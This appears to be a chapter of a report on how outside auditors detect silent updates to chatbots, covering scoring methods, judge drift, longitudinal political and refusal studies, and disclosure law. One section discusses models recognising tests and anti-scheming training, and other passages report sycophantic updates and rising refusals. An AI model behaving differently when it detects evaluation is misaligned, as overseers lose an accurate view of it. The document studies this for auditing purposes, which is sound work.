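To measure framing, an auditor has to ask a model for text, because a model ticking boxes on a questionnaire can't choose its emphasis or sources. The Swedish study asked models to write about 107 political propositions, using neutral, favourable and unfavourable requests. It sorted the results into five categories, from entirely for to entirely against, plus refusals. The neutral requests show what a model does by default, while the others show whether it will argue either side when asked. After an update, a model might remain balanced by default but become reluctant to argue one side.

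In the earlier example of whether a town should close its centre to cars, every answer may be that it depends on the town, so the auditor has to measure how the model reaches that conclusion.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides a five-point scale for hedging. An answer scores high only if it expresses uncertainty or presents real trade-offs; a list of disadvantages is not enough. Counting words such as "may" and "often" takes less work but is less reliable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* describes its own list of such words as unvalidated, and the automated scorers tried for that study did not agree reliably on subjective qualities.

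Emphasis is easier to count. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports the percentage of answers that discuss an issue in terms of economics, morality, fairness or security. A program can also list the organisations that each answer cites and calculate what share are, say, health agencies or retailers' associations. The auditor can record which side's arguments come first. If shopkeepers' losses open 20 of 50 answers in March and 35 of 50 in April, the rate has risen from 40% to 70%. This result covers only one question, and the auditor would need to test many other issues to show a general tendency to put business interests first.

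Open answers take more work to score and leave more room for disagreement. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran each prompt five times and had three models score every open answer, giving 15 scores per prompt. Pairs of scorers agreed on which side an answer took, or that it was neutral, 70 to 78 per cent of the time for open-weight models but only 40 to 58 per cent of the time for closed models. All three models' scores showed that loaded wording moved the answers in the expected direction, but the rate at which it reversed an open-weight model's position ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, depending on the scorer. An auditor can therefore have more confidence in the direction of a framing shift than in its size.

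Multiple-choice questions are an unreliable substitute, because the open-weight models' answers fell on the same side of an issue in both formats in only 70.6 per cent of matched cases.

### When the scoring model changes

The model that scores the answers can receive a silent update too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. An auditor who had switched to it would have found almost no difference between any two sets of answers.

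The remedy depends on how the new scorer differs from the old one. If it is uniformly more lenient, the auditor can adjust for that. If it ranks the answers differently, the auditor has to score the old answers again. If it gives every answer the same mark, it is useless. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial scores are enough to tell which of these has happened.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a continuous check in which the auditor keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, and regularly has the scoring model mark them again. Since the answers never change, any lasting shift in their marks must come from the scorer. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the scorer, the method correctly identified the scorer as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. Li also found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result raised false alarms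 in 75 per cent of trials when nothing had changed. An auditor who tests continuously therefore needs a method designed for repeated checks.

A simpler safeguard is to save every answer and score both versions' answers together, preferably with an open model whose weights the auditor keeps. The scorer's bias cancels out only if it affects both versions equally. Kaplan argues that it will, and that the scorer therefore need not be more capable than the model it scores. But if an update makes answers longer and the scorer rates longer answers as more cautious, the auditor will report a shift towards caution even if none occurred. A null test would not reveal this, because both of its samples come from the same version and share a style. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them.

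### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well to pass or behave badly because it expects no real consequences. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found explicit signs of this awareness in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

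An update can change how often a model recognises that it is being tested, which makes the old and new versions harder to compare. *The Evaluation Differential* cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test, in which case the improvement would be smaller in ordinary use.

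Two scoring models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for resemblance to a test. But among the self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests did not show larger or smaller shifts than the others. This is some reassurance about accidental changes, but not about a model that deliberately hides a change. Mixing in requests taken from real use would make a test harder to recognise. Multiple-choice questionnaires are especially easy to recognise as tests. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind the questions, 94 per cent of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the format.

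### What outsiders need

Auditors can do much of this with ordinary API access, but the best comparison runs the old and new versions side by side, which requires providers to keep old snapshots available. Kaplan's unmodified model scored up to three points differently on different servers, so comparing results from different months is less reliable. Once a snapshot is gone, archived answers are the only baseline. An archive should contain the full text of the questions and answers as well as the scores, so that a later scorer can read the answers from both versions.

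Each answer should also carry an identifier for the system that produced it. APIs often return a model name, but Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot verify it. An unverifiable identifier would still be useful if it changed whenever the weights, system prompt or safety classifiers did. An auditor could then group answers by system rather than by date, and would notice if a router had sent half of them to another model.

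Auditors have to keep their own record of the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, tools, language, and whether they used an app or the API. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that makes random choices more repeatable. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a seed only reduces variation within one snapshot and can't ensure that the provider is still serving that snapshot.

The terms of six of the nine providers on the Scorecard may also discourage testing. Cohere forbids using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have only the broader clauses on competing uses. Together AI, one of the hosts, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". An auditor who loses an account cannot collect that month's answers, and if the provider then replaces the model, nobody can collect them later.

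Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. The safe harbour could require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of that notice would matter, because a provider that knew in advance which account was running the test could treat it differently from other accounts.

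## What repeated testing of public models has found

Researchers have been repeating tests on public models since 2023. Some compared versions that a company had released under different names. Others sent the same questions to the same model name on different dates, which is how outsiders can detect a silent update. Comparisons of named versions are also relevant, because a company can move an alias from one version to the next without explaining how they differ.

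### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By summer 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to GPT-4 snapshots from March and June. In an early draft, the March snapshot correctly identified 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers and the June snapshot only 2.4 per cent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

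Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "composite" (not prime). They tried 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot classified nearly all of them as prime, and the June snapshot classified nearly all as composite. They concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

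Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. The June snapshot classified 98.7 per cent of all the numbers as composite (the paper gives 99.7 because of an addition error). Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the June snapshot, but only partly support their view of the March one. If the March snapshot still recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, it must have got about 70 per cent of the composites right to score 84 per cent overall. It couldn't have done that by always guessing "prime". The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues sampled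 from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March snapshot could easily identify even numbers but seems to have answered harder cases without doing the division. Asked about 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to divide by and responded that none was a factor, without showing any division.

Much of the drop came from the June snapshot ignoring an instruction to think step by step. The March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average, while the June snapshot wrote four, enough for "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March snapshot scored only 59.6 per cent. The same thing happened when they asked how many numbers in an interval were "happy", meaning that they reach 1 if you keep adding up the squares of their digits. Between the March and June snapshots, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent with the instruction but rose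 from 27 to 32 per cent without it.

### Why changed behaviour is not lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model gets its capabilities mainly from base-model training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for each update. Post-training can bring out or suppress a capability, and it is much cheaper, so companies do it regularly. A model may therefore stop doing something that it could still do if the user asked differently. In an October summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed "slightly different prompts" to get the same abilities out of GPT-4.

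Chen and colleagues tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems, asking for "the code only". The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. The June snapshot had put its code between triple quotation marks, which chat windows use for formatting but which make a program fail, so a product that ran the answers unedited would have broken. When they removed the extra text, the June snapshot solved 70 per cent of the problems and the March snapshot still solved 52 per cent. That gap is nine problems and may be partly due to chance, but the results give no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

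Chen and colleagues also asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The score on this test fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent because the June snapshot used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of its answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, because people build workflows around prompts that may then fail. Their objection shows that the published tests could not establish a loss of ability in GPT-4, but it does not rule one out.

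The opinion questions are better evidence of a real change than the prime numbers. Chen and colleagues asked both models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of them in March but only 22.1 per cent in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27 per cent of its opinions changed. To measure the noise, the researchers also asked each GPT-3.5 snapshot the questions twice. The March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8 per cent of them and the June snapshot to 7.0 per cent, so chance cannot explain most of the change between March and June.

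An overall score can hide changes of this kind. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Anyone could request these snapshots by date, so Chen and colleagues did not catch OpenAI changing a model in secret. Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and suspected that its novelty had worn off. But in a comment he reposted on his blog, Willison (2023) argued that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

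Tu and colleagues' *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers from month to month. Its score for answering questions about a Wikipedia passage fell from 58 per cent in March to 48 per cent in April. Results across the tests changed mostly in two steps, between March and April and between June and July, and the researchers inferred from this that OpenAI had updated the model. Scores did not decline steadily; the score for recognising emotions rose by four points in July and had lost nearly all of that gain by September.

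### Political drift between released versions

Much of the later research concerns politics, partly because many people now ask chatbots about it. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 per cent of American voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *“Turning right”?*, gave the Political Compass quiz to several versions of ChatGPT. All of them scored in the quiz's libertarian-left quarter, but newer versions were further to the right, and the difference was statistically significant. The study used more than 3,000 tests, and with that many even a very small shift can be significant, so significance is a poor guide to how much the answers changed.

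Desmarais's *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds* reports that the researchers suggest three possible causes: different training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot. These overlap, because a model's weights don't change while people talk to it, so conversations could change its underlying politics only if OpenAI used them to train a later version.

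In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They requested each model by a dated identifier so that it could not change during the study, and gave it the questionnaires with several different prompts. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models leaned less to the left, although they still imitated progressive personality profiles. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, but the two results are not fully independent because both teams used questionnaires and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither team caught a silent update. OpenAI had announced each new model, though users had no easy way to know that its politics might differ.

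*Changing Tunes*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers more companies and shows much more precisely when models changed. Every week for 36 weeks, the researchers asked leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics. The models mostly stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than on others. The shifts often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

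Hedging may account for part of the rightward drift. If a model starts slightly left of centre and begins to qualify its answers, its average score will move towards the centre, and therefore to the right, even if it never makes a conservative argument. The researchers based their questions on real changes in regulation, so a newer model may also have answered differently because its training data included more recent events.

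Kaplan describes a study by Naser (2026), *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, which tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. Like the work on ChatGPT's politics, it compares named versions, so it cannot show whether values also changed between releases.

### Two versions of Grok

Sometimes a model's average political score barely moves while its treatment of different users changes a great deal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In each one, a simulated user revealed a political identity through several messages about abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The study ran 50 conversations for each of five identities, from strongly liberal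 to strongly conservative. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 gave very different answers when they took a position, although their overall averages were close (5.10 and 4.72) if a refusal counts as a neutral 5. Grok 3's answers seemed to match the views of users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users, averaging 0.83 for the strongly conservative, but no longer moved towards liberal ones. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 by the last.

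The users with whom Grok would take a position also changed between versions. Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it did so mostly with liberals. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34 per cent of strongly liberal users at the first question, and by the second push it was doing so with 62 per cent of moderate conservatives.

Some of these averages come from very few answers. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice. Timoneda collected the February conversations before registering the plan for the main study, and only one AI judge scored this comparison, while two judges scored the rest. xAI released other versions between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, so the change could have come with any of them. Unlike the New York Times's replay of old prompts, this comparison involved two different models, so Timoneda cannot say what caused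 the difference or whether xAI intended it.

The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. Nobody can repeat it now that Grok 3 is no longer available. Anyone who thinks the script was unfair to Grok 3 can reread the saved answers but cannot test the model with a better script.

### Daily questions during the 2024 election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 forms, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". The work cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

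To compare such varied answers, the researchers used software that turns a text into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that something changed on a particular day. The distance doesn't show whether an answer moved left or right politically, and a jump could mean a new opinion or just a new way of declining to give one.

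Most of the models had no access to the internet, so news could not have changed their answers directly. Their answers still showed three jumps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October jump appeared only in GPT-4o, which the researchers were accessing through the alias gpt-4o. OpenAI switched that alias from its May snapshot to its August one that day or the next, which clearly explains the jump. This confirms that the method can detect a real change behind an alias.

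The jump on 3 September is harder to explain, because it affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The change in wording was mild. When asked to predict the vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been answering that an accurate prediction was "not possible", and afterwards it tended to apologise first. Both companies could have tightened their election safeguards at the same time, but an accidental change to the researchers' questions or settings seems at least as likely, since it would affect several companies' models at once. The researchers had requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated snapshot, which should not have changed. The name of the Perplexity model in the study also changed on 3 September, so the team may have been editing its own software around that date. However, the jump did not appear in Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which an accidental change might also have affected.

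The answers also varied from day to day, even with the temperature set to zero. When asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, Gemini discussed the investigation of his son on one date and classified documents on a later one. Neither answer reflected new events. Rounding on the servers probably explains much of this variation. Someone who had asked only on those two days could have mistaken the difference for an update.

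The researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens to save money. A version of Claude with web search often reached this limit while still restating the question, so its answers looked alike from one day to the next and the model appeared more stable than it was.

### A public tracker of refusals

AI Watchman is a public website that tracks which subjects models refuse to discuss. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* and have published its code and data. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, from gun policy to subjects that China censors. The system regularly asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat these passages and records refusals. It also runs the passages through OpenAI's moderation filter. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be about the subject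 than about offensive wording.

The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The tracker also recorded changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication, while Texas legislators were passing a bill to let people sue anyone who mails the medication. According to Metaxa and Engler, the refusals returned to their usual level a week later.

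The evidence that OpenAI was reacting to the news is thin. The tracker sorts its topics into 52 categories and follows several systems, so it produces hundreds of refusal rates in each round, and some will jump by chance. A category has about 60 passages on average, so three extra refusals raise its rate by five percentage points. Nearly any jump will also coincide with some political event. Metaxa, who helped build the tracker, has become more careful about the Israel result. The 2025 paper reported that refusals "substantially increased", while the 2026 article says only that they "may have".

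Refusing to copy out an encyclopedia article is different from refusing to answer a question about abortion. The tracker is most useful as an early warning. When a refusal rate jumps, a journalist can ask the model ordinary questions that week, before it changes back.

### A reversal in two months

Kirgis and colleagues found the largest change under a single name, when gpt-5-chat-latest went from mostly reinforcing a simulated user's delusions in August 2025 to mostly pushing back in October. Their measurements were not very precise. Two research assistants graded the conversations, and their overall scores for good and bad behaviour correlated at only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But moderate disagreement between graders is unlikely to reverse a ratio of ten to one, and the study's main results held whichever assistant's grades the researchers used, and also when GPT-5 did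 the grading.

The researchers tested on only two dates, so they could not tell whether the change was sudden or gradual. The distress training that OpenAI announced on 3 October probably explains part of the change.

### Thirty days of judgments about presidents

The most detailed recent record is *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which one person compiled using ordinary chat windows. Five chatbot set-ups rated 40 actions by the last four American administrations, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. They scored each action's long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5, with a confidence rating and a short comment. They also rated 15 hypothetical reforms. The testing took only 20 conversations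 a day and covered the chat applications that API monitors miss.

Vasilyev ran each prompt twice in a row to measure the noise. The two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. Scores from consecutive days differed by slightly more, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. After that, most of the chatbots drifted very little. A chatbot's judgments a month apart generally differed less than the judgments of chatbots from different companies. Three changes stood out, however.

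Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September and did not change back. Its comments on the presidential actions became nearly three times as long. Its average confidence in its scores for those actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores themselves moved closer to zero. The main signs to the user were a renamed private mode and, a day later, a missing "Think" option. Mistral had announced in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new interface in stages, but it did not name the model behind the new interface, so the change in judgment was effectively silent.

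Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days. Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day when their training data ended. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 per cent longer, and it rated the reforms as less beneficial and less controversial. On 22 September it answered January again, and its comments and ratings of controversy returned to normal. Models are often wrong about themselves, but it would be a strange coincidence for the stated date and the style to switch together. Vasilyev reasonably suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. It was apparently not Sonnet 5.5, which gave a date of June 2026 when it appeared in the application on 28 September. Anthropic's promise to keep weights fixed applies to model IDs in its API, so a substitution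 in the chat application would not necessarily break it.

The episode with Opus 5 left fewer clues. On five days between 15 and 21 September, the model judged all four administrations more neutrally at both effort settings. At the higher setting, the share of actions that scored exactly zero rose from 2.5 to 14.3 per cent, and words of doubt such as "uncertain" appeared in twice as many comments. Opus 5 gave the same training date throughout, and its comments were no longer than usual. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have been testing something connected with the release, but that is a guess based on the timing. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

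The evidence for the Opus episode is somewhat weaker than for the Sonnet one, because Vasilyev picked out the five days by their unusual scores. As a check, Vasilyev compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed at the 5 per cent threshold. This test treats the days as interchangeable, so its p-values will be too small if a chatbot's answers tend to resemble those of the day before. The Sonnet result has the same weakness, but its days can be separated by the model's stated training date, independently of the model's judgments.

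Vasilyev used a single English wording and chose the presidential actions with help from Opus 5, one of the models under test. Those choices limit what readers can conclude about presidents from the scores. They matter less for detecting changes, because the wording and actions stayed the same every day.

### Agreement on direction, less on causes

*Changing Tunes* and the studies of ChatGPT's politics all found newer models further to the right than older ones, which were usually left of centre. One plausible cause is deliberate training for neutrality. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic says it wants "political even-handedness" and that OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias. If a company moves a left-leaning model to the centre, the model's answers to a questionnaire will shift to the right. New training data could have the same effect, and nobody outside the companies can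 tell the two causes apart. Neither explanation fits Grok well, since Grok 4.3 became less accommodating to liberals while continuing to accommodate conservatives.

Some tests also found that models became more cautious. GPT-4 stopped answering most opinion questions between March and June 2023, models hedged more over the 36 weeks of *Changing Tunes*, and Mistral's chatbot became less confident overnight. But Grok 4.3 took positions sooner than Grok 3 did, so the pattern doesn't hold across the industry.

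Kaplan points out that Chen, Tu, Naser, Kirgis and their colleagues do not state the smallest change their tests could detect. This omission matters little for a finding as large as the reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest, but it matters more when a study finds that a score stayed the same.

The causes are clearest where a company left a public record. The table covers only changes that researchers observed under a single model name. It leaves out *ChatLog*, which could date its changes only to within about a month.

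| Model and date | What changed | Best available explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2024 | Wording and content of election answers | OpenAI moved the alias to a newer snapshot |
| Several GPT and Claude models, 3 September 2024 | Mild changes in wording | Unknown; possibly the researchers' own software |
| Several models, 24 September 2024 | Answers to some election questions | Unknown |
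| GPT-4.1, August 2025 | More refusals about Israel | Unknown; chance is possible |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | More refusals about abortion medication for about a week | Unknown; chance is possible |
| gpt-5-chat-latest, August to October 2025 | Far less reinforcement of delusions | Probably training that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT |
| Claude Opus 5, 15–21 September 2026 | More neutral judgments on five days | Unknown |
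| Claude Sonnet 5, 18–24 September 2026 | Longer comments and different ratings on six days | Probably a different model or configuration |
| Mistral's chatbot, 27 September 2026 | Longer, milder and less confident judgments | Move to a new interface with an unnamed model |

More testing now would not settle the unknown cases, because the systems that gave those answers may no longer exist. Anthropic could probably explain the September 2026 episodes from its records of what it was serving on those days. The researchers' software logs would be the first place to look for an explanation of the September 2024 jumps.

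## When a change should be disclosed, and what the notice should say

Disclosure would matter less if people could tell for themselves when a model had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested this in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; final version 2025), using face-recognition software rather than chatbots. They asked 252 people to look through search results for other photographs of the person in an American Civil War portrait. Each participant did eight searches, and for each one the website randomly used one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021, without revealing which. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

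The newer model returned 20 results on average and the older one 378, and participants could see the number of results when they made their judgements. They were still right in only 48.9 per cent of 1,764 comparisons, no better than chance. They detected 57 per cent of the changes, but also reported a change in 62 per cent of the comparisons where there was none. These rates suggest that participants tended to suspect a change whether or not there was one, which is a simpler reading than Mohanty and colleagues' conclusion that people were better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed.

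Although the switch was hidden, people spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the newer model and were more likely to declare a match. They found 63 per cent of the matching photographs in their results, compared with 56 per cent with the older model. An update can therefore change people's decisions without their knowing about it.

These participants had little practice, and nearly every search used a different portrait, which made the models harder to compare. Regular users of a chatbot know it much better, and some ChatGPT users noticed when OpenAI began rerouting their messages in September 2025. But the high rate of false alarms is a reason to be cautious about complaints that a model has changed, especially when nobody has saved its earlier answers.

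Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website, Civil War Photo Sleuth, to keep diaries for two weeks. They knew a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody told them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Their explanations often conflicted. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one thought the new model could read writing on the photographs. A notice that only announces a "new model" leaves people to guess what has changed.

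Microsoft's *Notify users about changes*, one of the company's design guidelines for AI products, recommends telling users when a system "adds or updates its capabilities", so that they can adjust their expectations. Its example is a fitness tracker that gets better at counting steps on hills and stairs. The guideline also warns that an update can make a system worse at some tasks even if it improves overall. But it focuses on capabilities, so it's unclear whether a company should announce that a chatbot has become more cautious about politics if its abilities haven't changed.

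### Three proposals and one invented update

Suppose a company adds a line to its chatbot's system prompt: "On disputed policy questions, avoid firm conclusions." Before the edit, the chatbot's answers about rent control usually stated that it reduces the supply of housing. Afterwards, they state that it may reduce the supply and that economists disagree about how much. The answers still favour the same conclusion, so this is a framing shift. In the company's tests, the share of heavily hedged answers to policy questions rises from 20 to 45 per cent, while accuracy and refusals stay the same.

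Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty. A capability trigger applies when an update moves a benchmark score past a set threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses, or gives it a new dangerous capability. The company must then fully re-evaluate the model. The rent-control edit doesn't meet any of these conditions.

A drift trigger requires the company to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold. Whether the edit would reach the threshold depends on the prompts. If only 50 out of 5,000 concern disputed policies, even a marked change in the answers to those 50 will barely affect the average. A separate set of policy questions would be much more likely to detect the change.

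Under a component trigger, a company must log any change to part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier or the router, within a fixed period. The rent-control edit qualifies, but so would a trivial one, such as correcting a comma in the prompt. This trigger is reliable because nobody has to measure the effect of a change first. For the same reason, the log might show that the prompt changed on 3 March but not that answers about rent control had softened.

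Abraham and Bucknall expect regulators and companies to negotiate the numerical thresholds. They also warn that companies could optimise their models for the reference prompts while other behaviour drifts.

Ferrario and Hatherley would base disclosure on measured changes in what they call a system's trustworthiness profile. The provider first lists the qualities that matter in a particular setting, such as accuracy, robustness and effective human oversight, and decides how to measure each one. If an update moves the system out of its approved range, the provider must take stronger action, such as reassessing the system or restoring the old version. For updates within the range, the rule is:

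disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the set of measurements taken when the system was first deployed, mₜ is the set taken after the update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest way to calculate Δ is to add up the changes in the individual measurements, ignoring whether each went up or down.

Suppose the chatbot's profile has three measurements: accuracy, the share of harmful requests refused, and the share of policy answers that are heavily hedged. The first two don't change and the third rises from 0.20 to 0.45, so Δ is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, the company must disclose the edit. If the profile had left out hedging, Δ would be zero and users would not be told about the edit. So the choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the threshold.

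Because the rule always compares the system with the version first deployed, it can catch gradual drift. Three updates that each raised the hedging rate by 0.04 would together exceed the threshold, although none would do so alone. But the fixed baseline can miss a reversal. If the company removed the new line from the prompt a year later, the hedging rate would return to 0.20 and Δ to zero, so the rule would require no notice, even though users had spent a year getting used to the cautious answers. Comparing each update with the previous version as well as the original would solve this.

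*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website that draws on research by the nonprofit Future Society, proposes matching the level of risk assessment to the type of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive assessment. Minor performance improvements would need a simpler one or none, and regulators would encourage updates that improve safety.

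The article is based on an analysis of 143 updates by five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. It reports that 61.1 per cent of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8 per cent concentrated on safety and security. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the analysis counted wider deployment as a possible source of risk. The article's examples of updates that should trigger a comprehensive assessment include the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones.

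Under this scheme, the rent-control edit would probably get a light assessment or none, since it adds no capability, feature or platform. The article also recommends standard public documentation for all model changes, which would cover the edit only if a new system prompt counts as a change to the model.

Sorting updates by type works badly when a company misjudges what an update will do. The article cites the flattering version of GPT-4o as a warning, but OpenAI had introduced that update as an improvement in how the model guided conversations, so a company could easily have classified it as minor.

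### What the law requires now

None of these proposals is law. The European Union, California and New York all have rules on changes to AI models or systems, but those rules were written mainly for safety and give companies considerable freedom to decide which changes count.

The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, meaning those whose purpose could affect people's safety or rights. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a change qualifies if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider must then have the system assessed again. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count.

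An edit to a medical triage tool's prompt could meet this definition if the edit changed how doctors supervised the tool's recommendations. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about rent control is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

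The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date. This documentation is meant for regulators and companies that build on the model, so updating it does not notify the public. The code's stricter chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A system prompt is part of the system around the model, so editing the prompt alone would not normally fall under that chapter.

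The Commission has also issued guidelines that use computing power to set a threshold for substantial modification. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold is mainly relevant to fine-tuning. Editing a prompt requires no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the answers. Post-training that shifted a model's values could reach it, but only if the training used enough computing power.

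*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires developers of frontier models to issue a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It defines frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

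The law's definitions don't include "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is large enough to require disclosure. Each of these companies therefore sets its own threshold. It must follow its published framework, and must publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports too, but they don't have to publish a framework explaining what triggers one.

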